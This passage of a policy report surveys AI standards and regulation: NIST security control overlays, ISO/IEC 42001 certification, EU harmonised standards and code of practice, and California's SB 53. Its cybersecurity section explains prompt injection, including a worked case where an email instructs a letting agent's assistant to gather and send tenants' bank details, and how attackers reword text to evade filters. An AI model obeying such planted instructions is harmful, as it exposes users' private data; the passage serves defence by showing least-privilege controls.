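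However, the framework does not tell banks what they must do, and it sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A cautious bank will probably treat it as a list of likely questions and prepare answers. That would restore some of the discipline of SR 11-7, though banks would still lack the certainty it gave them about what examiners want.

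Rules on suppliers may matter just as much for licensed models. In September, the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed new guidance on managing the risks of working with other companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November, they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). A bank depends on its supplier to say when a licensed model will change and whether other customers have found failures. If the final guidance leads banks to require these disclosures in their contracts, it could improve validation even while SR 26-2 still excludes the models themselves.

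## Cybersecurity controls

Tests find only some of an AI system's weaknesses, so a company also needs safeguards, called controls, that keep working when somebody attacks the system. Security engineers choose many of these from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. A control can be technical, such as encrypting a laptop, or organisational, such as removing an employee's access on their last day.

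### Baselines and overlays

The catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, and few organisations need them all. An organisation first rates how much damage would follow if a system leaked or corrupted information or stopped working. A moderate rating means serious damage, and a high rating means severe or catastrophic damage. Each rating has a baseline, or starting list of controls.

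An overlay adapts a list of security controls to one kind of system. NIST's bulletin *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. An overlay can add a control, change its wording, explain how to apply it or fill in a value that the catalogue leaves blank. For example, control RA-05 covers scanning for vulnerabilities but lets each organisation decide how often to scan. In a draft outline of an overlay, NIST (2026) calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or the software that feeds it, and at intervals based on risk.

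NIST started its overlay project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026, it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the September executive order. The project has five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in a series of reports numbered IR 8605, released in this order:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
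| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine failures |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, with one use case for single agents and another for several working together |

The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then planned to issue drafts of the first two reports by June 2026. In early December 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the 2025 concept paper and the January outline for predictive AI. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

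Agents come last in that order, although Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a profile or overlay specifically for agents among the most common requests that NIST received. For now, a company that deploys an agent has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

The outline covers 11 example controls. It adds explanation to all of them and fills in a value for one, RA-05, but does not change what any of them requires. Five are in the baseline for moderate-impact systems, and the other six come from elsewhere in the catalogue. This suggests that existing controls suit predictive AI fairly well. However, predictive AI is the easier case, and NIST also asked reviewers whether new controls are needed.

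NIST assumes that organisations using the overlays have already implemented the moderate baseline. That baseline may be enough for one of the outline's examples, a system that forecasts when machines need maintenance. It looks too low for a frontier developer, because the theft of a model that can help with biological weapons could be catastrophic. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

### The Cyber AI Profile and secure development

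NIST is also writing a broader document for managers of security programmes. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary draft numbered IR 8596, adds advice on AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which lists the results a security programme should achieve. Unlike AI 600-1, it is limited to cybersecurity. Its three focus areas are protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to protect other systems ("Defend") and dealing with attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). A restaurant chain could use the first for its ordering chatbot, the second for software that sorts security alerts and the third to prepare staff for convincing fake emails.

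At a workshop on the draft in January 2026, participants asked for more examples involving agents, more use cases, help with testing and a version they could filter like a spreadsheet. NIST reports that they also wanted the profile to avoid overly specific guidance, which would soon go out of date, but needed detailed help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations. NIST could meet both requests by keeping the profile general and putting the details in the overlays, provided it publishes them.

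NIST received more than 1,400 comments and arranged further working sessions from April. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) still referred to the next draft as future work.

In 2024, NIST published the final version of SP 800-218A, which extends its framework for secure software development to generative AI and foundation models. NIST says the document identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them. AI developers have to protect training data and model weights from tampering as well as source code, because an attacker who alters the data or the weights can change how a model behaves without touching the code.

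### Controls that largely carry over

Access control assumes that an organisation can tell who or what is making a request and decide what to allow. Organisations can do both for AI systems. NIST applies access control to software services and AI agents as well as people, and suggests separate identities for training, running and monitoring a model. If a customer chatbot and a training job share an account, someone who takes over the chatbot may also be able to alter the training data, and the logs won't show which system made the change.

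Logs for an AI system need to contain more than logs for ordinary software do. To understand why an assistant sent a strange payment, investigators need the model version, the text the model read and every tool it used. That text may include customers' confidential information, so the company also has to protect the logs and delete them when it no longer needs them.

Asset inventories and configuration records need extra entries for models, machine-learning libraries and data pipelines. Changes to these may matter more than changes to ordinary software. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so it expands the review of proposed changes to include that behaviour.

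Supplier checks still apply to AI models, but customers can detect tampering during delivery much more easily than a backdoor that was in the model from the start. Workshop participants suggested digital signatures and AI bills of materials. A signature can show that nobody has changed a model file since the supplier signed it, but not that the training data was free of malicious examples.

### Model weights as an asset

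Model weights are stored in files, so a developer can encrypt them, limit who can reach them and record each access. However, a thief needs to copy them only once, and the developer cannot revoke a stolen copy as it could a stolen password. Encryption protects weights better in storage than in use, because servers usually have to decrypt them to run the model. Some staff who maintain those servers may therefore be able to reach the weights.

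Model weights are large files, so a developer can make them slow to steal by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 megabyte a second. The servers could still send about 250 text answers of 4 kilobytes each every second, but copying the weights would take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, which would give monitoring staff time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee who could remove a storage drive, so the developer would need physical security too.

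Information can also leave through the model's answers. NIST's outline extends a control on data theft, SC-07(10), to cover people who use a model to extract its training data or learn about it. A traffic limit does little against this, because each answer is small and looks like ordinary use. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns across many questions, which is harder than noticing one large transfer.

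### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that causes a model to follow their instructions instead of its operator's. The text could be in a web page, a CV or an email, so the attacker may not need an account on the system.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language that many databases use. An attacker types a command into a form field meant for a name, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the user's input, so that the database treats the input only as data.

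Language models have no fully reliable way to separate instructions from the data they process. A model receives its operator's instructions and the text of an email it is reading as one sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

NIST's outline for predictive AI calls for checking inputs for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This works well when the expected input is a machine's temperature, because the system can reject anything that isn't a number in a plausible range. It works less well for an assistant that reads email, where "Please send the March invoices to our new accountant" could be a normal request or an attempted theft. Telling them apart may require knowing who wrote the message and what they are allowed to see.

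Filters trained to recognise malicious text can help, but even low error rates produce frequent mistakes. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day and ten contain an attack. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would miss one attack every two days. It would also flag about 100 harmless emails a day, so fewer than one in ten flagged emails would be malicious. Attackers would also change their wording to evade the filter, which would reduce the share of attacks it catches.

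Input checking is useful as an early layer of defense for generative AI, but it gives much weaker assurance than it does for a database. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Under that security model, a company would keep testing and revising its filters after release, and would plan for some attacks to succeed.

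### Flaws without a patch

Engineers can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code, change them and send customers an update. The catalogue's control on fixing flaws, SI-02, builds on this by requiring organisations to install security updates within a period they set.

A flaw in a model's learned behaviour often has no specific lines of code that a developer can correct. Suppose a programming assistant sometimes recommends an unsafe way to store passwords. Its developer can train it on better examples, change its instructions or filter its answers. Retraining might reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.2% for popular programming languages but leave it at 3% for an old one that nobody tested. It could also make the assistant worse at something else. Megas and colleagues say that some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or its training data, which makes them hard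 to mitigate even after someone has found them.

Vulnerability scanners can find an outdated machine-learning library by comparing its version number with a list of known flaws, but they cannot find the bad password advice that way.

SI-02 could still transfer with changes. A company could set a short deadline for limiting the damage, for instance by switching off a tool within a day. It could set a separate target for reducing the failure rate, and measure the rate on new prompts after each attempted fix. A customer that licenses the model can limit the damage itself but usually depends on its supplier to reduce the failure rate.

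### Identifiers and severity scores

Security teams track flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how hard the flaw is to exploit and whether it exposes data. An identifier is most useful when others can reproduce the flaw and know which product versions have it.

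Faults in the ordinary software around a model often meet those conditions. In 2025, for example, Microsoft published and fixed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have exposed a company's data.

A learned weakness is harder to record. For example, researchers might deceive a hosted model in 30 of 1,000 attempts. If the developer then updates the model without changing its name, the same method might still work in 4 of 1,000 attempts, and customers who see only the name can't tell which rate applies to them. Severity is just as unclear because it depends on the application. A weakness that is trivial in an app that suggests wording may be serious in one that can make payments.

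A useful report on such a weakness would include the version details that Yu and colleagues recommend recording, the connected tools, and the numbers of attempts and successes. The severity score should apply to a product that uses the model, since the product determines what a deceived model can do. One report could then lead to several scores, one for each product, and the companies that sell the products would have to calculate most of them.

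Identifiers for kinds of attack transfer more easily. NIST's outline links each control to numbered attacks in the agency's taxonomy, a list of ways to attack machine-learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft update of that taxonomy, open for comment until December 18, 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft has a new index of attacks on agents. The attack numbers help two companies establish that they face the same kind of problem, but they do not show a customer whether a particular model is vulnerable.

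### Least privilege for an email assistant

The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-06, limits users and programs to the access they need for their assigned tasks. For this to work, an organisation must be able to list those tasks, and something other than the program must enforce the limits. The control suits a language model because it does not rely on the program always behaving well.

Suppose a letting agent, who rents out flats for their owners, has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, answers questions about flats and books viewings. The mailbox holds 40,000 messages from 2,000 people, and some of the messages contain tenants' bank details. The easiest way to set up the assistant is to let it use the letting agent's account, with permission to read, send and delete anything.

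An email arrives that looks like a question about a flat but contains text telling the assistant to collect bank details and send them to the sender. If the filters miss this text and the model follows it, an assistant with full access can collect and send the details.

To apply least privilege, the letting agent's software supplier would give the assistant a separate account with only the permissions its tasks require. To answer a question, the assistant needs to read the sender's earlier messages and the public details of the flats. It also needs to reply to the sender and add viewings to the calendar, but it doesn't need to write to anyone else or delete email.

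A conventional program would enforce limits on which emails the model can read and where it can send replies. When an email arrives, the program looks up the sender, gives the model that person's correspondence and accepts only a reply to the same address. The model never receives the password to the mailbox.

| What the deceived assistant tries to do | With full access | With least privilege |
|---|---|---|
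| Search for tenants' bank details | It finds them | It can read only the sender's own correspondence |
| Forward messages to another address | It sends them | The program rejects the new recipient |
| Delete the attacker's email | It deletes it | It has no permission to delete |
| Book viewings that nobody will attend | It books them | It books them, up to any limit the supplier has set |

The limit on reading is particularly important because the attacker sent the original email and would receive any reply to it. If the supplier restricted only the recipients, the assistant could still search all 40,000 messages and put the bank details in its reply. With both limits, the attacker can obtain only public information and messages they sent or received.

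The program rejects a forwarded message because of its address, so it doesn't need to detect the deception. An instruction to the model, such as "never forward bank details", would not give the same protection, because the attack works by getting the model to disregard its instructions. Doshi and colleagues likewise had a separate program enforce the rules for their calendar agent.

The restrictions make the assistant less useful. The agent can no longer ask it what the plumber wrote about a tenant's boiler, because that requires reading two people's messages. The supplier could allow such searches when the agent asks directly, but have the assistant show the answer only to the agent and take no other action. Misleading text in the plumber's email could still lead to a wrong answer, but the assistant could not send anyone's details elsewhere.

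Human approval can cover some of the remaining cases. If the assistant handles 80 emails a day and 70 are routine, the agent might reasonably check the other ten replies before they go out. If the agent has to approve all 80, they will probably start clicking "send" without reading them.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows its tasks in advance. Giving it every permission it might need defeats the purpose of the control. In its outline, NIST expects permissions to change over time, and a company could grant them for one task and remove them when the task ends. But another program or a person has to decide what each task needs. If the model makes that decision after reading an attacker's text, the attacker can influence the permissions.

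### Whether AI security needs new controls

Some security specialists regard AI security as mostly ordinary security applied to a new kind of software. OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* quotes Victoria Pillitteri of NIST, who summarised this long-standing view at a workshop by describing AI systems as in many ways "just smart software". She added that NIST should adapt existing knowledge rather than start from scratch. The article also reports that NIST's emerging guidance is moving towards newer approaches.

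The email example supports Pillitteri's view, because a familiar control prevented the worst outcome even though the model failed completely. The requests to NIST also support it. Besides an overlay, the Technology Policy Institute lists limited credentials, least privilege, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy. People who want guidance specifically for agents are largely asking for established controls, adapted to a program that chooses its own actions.

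The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, matches 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 existing frameworks. A match shows only that a control is relevant to a vulnerability. Input checking, for example, is relevant to prompt injection but cannot reliably prevent it.

The case for new controls is strongest where security depends on the model's own behaviour. Existing controls do not specify how often a model may follow malicious instructions before a company should withhold the model, or how many attacks a tester should try. They also give little guidance on fixes that make a failure rarer without eliminating it. A new control could require developers to measure the success rate of attacks before release and after each update, with stricter limits for products that can spend money or send private data.

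Companies should still start with ordinary security, because it reduces the damage from failures that nobody has found yet. For example, keeping the owner's password from an AI assistant should come before buying an advanced prompt filter.

Ordinary security controls do much less to prevent harmful use by people who are allowed to use a model. A customer who gets the model's help with malicious software has not stolen data or broken into the system. Access controls can limit who uses the model, but the developer also needs safeguards on its answers. To help developers, NIST has proposed mapping the controls in SP 800-53 to AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse, but says it will do this only if it has the resources.

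## Management systems, certification and legal effect

Management system standards apply to an organisation rather than its products, so they deal with cases where a company has good tests and security controls but fails to use them. For example, someone may skip a test before a busy launch, or an old account may stay open because nobody is responsible for closing it. The main management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023.

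### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 has ten clauses and an annex of 38 controls grouped under nine objectives, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a guide from the vendor Nexurion. The standard shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a company already certified under ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise most of the procedure.

Suppose a travel company sells an assistant, built on another firm's model, that answers questions about visas and books flights. Its directors first write an AI policy and assign roles, giving one manager the authority to stop a release. Staff then list the company's AI systems and assess the risks of each. For example, wrong visa advice could leave a family stranded at an airport. Staff also carry out an impact assessment, which considers effects on people and society as well as on the company.

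The company then selects controls for those risks. For the visa risk, it might test the assistant's answers before every update and have a specialist review complaints. It lists the controls it uses in a statement of applicability, which also gives reasons for leaving out any of the 38 controls.

After that, the company has to check that people do what the documents describe. An internal audit might find that staff released an update without running the visa tests. The company has to correct that and deal with the cause. If the tests take two days and nobody had allowed time for them, software that blocks untested releases would probably work better than a reminder. Senior managers regularly review the results, and the cycle starts again.

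### What an auditor examines

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and a national accreditation body checks that the certification bodies are competent. The think tank CEPA reports that ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for certification bodies since 2025. In January 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first certification body that the UK Accreditation Service accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

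A certification audit has two stages. According to the audit firm Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, the auditor first reviews the design of the management system, including the inventory of AI systems and the impact assessments. In the second stage, the auditor samples evidence that the company has run the system as designed. At the travel company, the auditor might pick three recent updates and ask for the test records of each. After certification, the auditor returns for surveillance audits and pays special attention to AI systems added since the second stage. A serious AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit, according to the guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026).

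An auditor could do all of this without asking the assistant a single question about visas.

Before the audit, the company and the auditor agree on the certificate's scope. The travel company could include the assistant and leave out a separate model that sets ticket prices. The certificate would then provide no evidence about the pricing model, although customers who see the badge on the company's website may assume it does.

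Several frontier developers hold certificates, and their descriptions of the scope vary:

- Anthropic (2025) announced certification of its "AI management system", without listing products. The auditor was Schellman, which the US accreditation body ANAB had accredited.
- At Microsoft, Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, named two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.
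- Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system for its consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as AI producer and AI provider.

OpenAI's description is the broadest of the four because it includes models. A certificate for Copilot covers how Microsoft manages Copilot, so it provides little evidence of how the company handles a model that only its own researchers can use. Scope can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which covers its security and privacy audits, lists ChatGPT Enterprise under all three audit programmes but ChatGPT Business under only two.

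### A certified process and an uncertified model

All of these certificates attest to an organisation's process, not to a model's safety. CEPA notes, for example, that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT will always be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the standard's control 6.2.4, for example, directs organisations to define and document verification and validation measures but does not prescribe any.

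Suppose the travel company plans to ask its assistant 50 visa questions before each update, and a rival with a similar product plans to ask 5,000. If the questions are independent and neither company finds a failure, the travel company's failure rate could be as high as 6%, and the rival's as high as 0.06%. Both companies can satisfy the control because both have defined and documented their measures. But if the rival runs short of time and asks only 3,000 questions, an auditor could fault it for departing from its plan and pass the travel company, even though the rival asked 60 times as many questions.

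A good auditor might challenge the 50-question test if the travel company's own risk assessment rated wrong visa advice as severe. But the auditor would have to rely on judgement, because the standard sets no minimum. An auditor would also have to rely on judgement when reviewing a frontier developer's tests of whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Assuming little and guaranteeing little

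Management system standards arguably transfer to frontier AI better than any other kind. A hazard study needs a design to examine and a numerical risk limit needs failure data, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 needs an organisation that can assign duties, keep records and correct mistakes, as a frontier developer can. A company can apply the clauses published in 2023 to a model released this month. A Synthesia spokesman told CEPA that standards had given the AI video company structure for managing risk, while prescriptive laws struggled to keep up with the technology.

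The objection is that a requirement general enough to fit every technology cannot be very specific to any one of them. A developer can meet it with weak or strong tests, and the certificate does not show which were used.

Both points are right, because a certificate's value depends mostly on criteria that the company sets for itself, which the public often cannot see. A buyer who wants to know whether the travel company's assistant gives good visa advice should ask for the test plan and results. The certificate offers some assurance that the company followed the plan.

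The standard also relies on more assumptions than its supporters suggest. Internal audits and corrective action depend on finding failures, tracing their causes and preventing a repeat. This works for errors such as wrong visa advice, which produce a steady supply of complaints, but much less well for catastrophes, because the first failure a company sees may be one it cannot correct. Audits may also be too infrequent, since a developer may release several models between them.

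### Four standards compared

Trout and colleagues compared ISO/IEC 42001 with three alternatives, looking for standards that insurers could use when deciding whether to cover a company's AI agents. The alternatives were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework together with its generative AI profile, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1.

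| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First released | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Certification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revision | Every few years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |
| Main subject | Management of any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system | Cybersecurity of systems based on language models | AI agents that businesses deploy |
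| Technical detail | Little or none | Moderate, as suggestions | Extensive | Extensive |
| Minimum test scores | No | No | No | Yes |
| False answers (hallucinations) | No mention; the nearest item is control 6.2.4 | A named risk, with recommended safeguards | A general check on outputs | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

The largest difference is in the row on test scores. Trout and colleagues compare it to asking whether a car can stop within a certain distance rather than whether it has brakes. AIUC-1 would require the travel company to add particular safeguards, such as citations that users can check, and to pass an outside evaluation, while ISO/IEC 42001 would let the company decide for itself what to do about false answers.

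Requirements as specific as these go out of date quickly, which is why AIUC-1 changes every quarter. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it more rigid and burdensome and "something of a moving target". A small company might pass in March and need new safeguards by June. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem by leaving out the detail.

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that sells AIUC-1. They disclosed this, applied the same criteria to all four documents and worked from the published texts. The choice of criteria still favours AIUC-1, because test scores are more useful to an insurer pricing cover than to a hospital setting up its first AI policy. The comparison covers the documents' contents, not whether certified companies have fewer accidents.

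AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A customer can therefore use it to learn something about the travel company's assistant, but it does not fill the gap for a frontier developer. None of the four offers a certificate that a frontier model has met a minimum safety standard.

### How voluntary standards gain legal weight

A voluntary standard can affect a lawsuit. If a stranded family sued the travel company in the United States, the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, partly by weighing the cost of further precautions against the harm they would have prevented. Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate alone would almost never settle that question, although the test records behind it could help the company's defence. They also expect American courts to rely on the NIST framework more than on ISO/IEC 42001. In cybersecurity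 cases, courts have relied on NIST's free, public framework and have rarely cited ISO/IEC 27001.

Voluntary standards can become compulsory. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its standards were optional at first, but electrical codes came to rely on them. In 1996 it introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when a damaged wire begins to spark, and the US electrical code required the device three years later. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements may account for part of the drop. This process took decades for electricity, but lawmakers in the European Union and California have tried to give AI standards legal effect while committees are still writing them.

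### Harmonised standards in the European Union

Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. According to the Commission, the authorities then have to prove that the company broke the rules. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it complies.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on a system's purpose. Software that sorts job applications, for example, is high-risk whether or not it contains a frontier model.

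EN 18286:2026 was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it gained legal effect on October 14, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it.

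The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) lists the requirements of Article 17 of the Act and finds nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning for legal compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 does include data controls, but a company can choose not to select them. A firm selling hiring software could therefore hold a valid ISO certificate without having a procedure for reporting serious incidents to a regulator.

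EN 18286 closes those gaps, but it too is about how a provider organises its work. If the hiring firm follows it, the firm's quality management is presumed lawful. Other standards in the series cover whether the software is accurate enough.

The series is late. Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, gives the original deadline as April 2025 and a revised one as August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to take effect. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed standards to skip the final vote if the public consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). This saved time but somewhat weakened consensus, which is much of the reason people trust standards.

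The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. Companies can thus follow EN 18286 more than a year before they have to meet the duties it covers.

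### The code of practice for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard covers the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The MLex article *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed work on such a standard so that it can first test the existing code of practice. Independent experts wrote that code in 2025, and the Commission has endorsed it.

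The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to do the following:

1. Write a safety and security framework, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. Assess at least four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for others.
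3. Define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decide with a safety margin whether the risk is acceptable.
4. Test the model, in most cases with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
5. Add safeguards to the model and protect its weights from theft.
6. Send the AI Office a report that explains why releasing the model is justified.
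7. Assign responsibility and resources for this work, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is far more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor using the ISO standard would ask whether a developer had identified its risks, whereas the AI Office can ask why a developer's report leaves out cyberattacks. Developers still choose their own risk tiers, so two signatories could accept different amounts of risk.

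Article 55 of the Act lets a developer that signs the code rely on it to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

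The practical benefit of signing is knowing what evidence the Commission will look for. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, so even a modest reduction in legal uncertainty is valuable.

Delaying a formal standard seems sensible. The committees have struggled to finish standards for narrower systems, and a standard for frontier models would have to settle testing questions that researchers still disagree on. But the delay means developers and regulators will work for longer from a document that lets developers choose the numbers that are hardest to set.

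### California's SB 53

California instead made developers' own frameworks enforceable. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

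The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and does not specify how much of one a developer must adopt. A company could explain that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 to assign duties and the NIST framework to organise its risk register, then set its capability thresholds without reference to either.

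A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited misleading statement. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. For example, the state can sue a developer for not having outside biologists test every new model, but only if the developer's framework promised those tests.

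This gives companies a reason to promise less. Certification creates a similar incentive, because a certified company gets into trouble if it sets an ambitious test plan and then misses it. The law limits the problem by requiring a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Customers and journalists can then see when a developer drops a promise, although the state cannot stop it from doing so.

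An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance from 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law requires only that a developer describe how it uses third parties. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the damage to its reputation from losing such a case would probably matter more.

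California's SB 53 also has gaps in what developers must report. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas signatories of the EU's code must report such a theft within days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, called that omission a mistake.

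Policy groups disagree about whether disclosure is enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, takes a similar view but argues that governments should be able to check companies' claims and that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment.

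The supporters' case is persuasive for a first law, because no tested standard yet exists for agencies to impose. It weakens if the disclosures never lead to such a standard. SB 53 makes some provision for this. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions that reflect "widely accepted national and international standards".

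New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced further bills in December 2026, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when that report was published. If Congress passed it as written, developers could lose some of their duties under SB 53 before California had published more than one or two of its yearly reports.

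## Evidence on how well the adapted standards work

Lawmakers now rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves, and customers rely on certificates. People who say that a standard "works" may mean that organisations adopt it, that they meet its requirements, or that meeting them reduces harm. For example, a hospital can adopt a hand-washing policy that its staff ignore, or its staff can follow the policy but prevent no infections because the soap is ineffective.

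| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: do organisations use the standard? | Published policies, certificates and surveys | Assuming that a company follows a policy because it has published one |
| Conformity: do they meet its requirements? | Audits of records and practice against each requirement | Judging only the documents |
| Effect: does meeting it reduce harm? | Rates of harm among similar organisations that do and do not meet it | Crediting the standard with differences that already existed |

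### Adoption

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, found that twelve companies had kept the promise they made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a frontier safety framework. Six others had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

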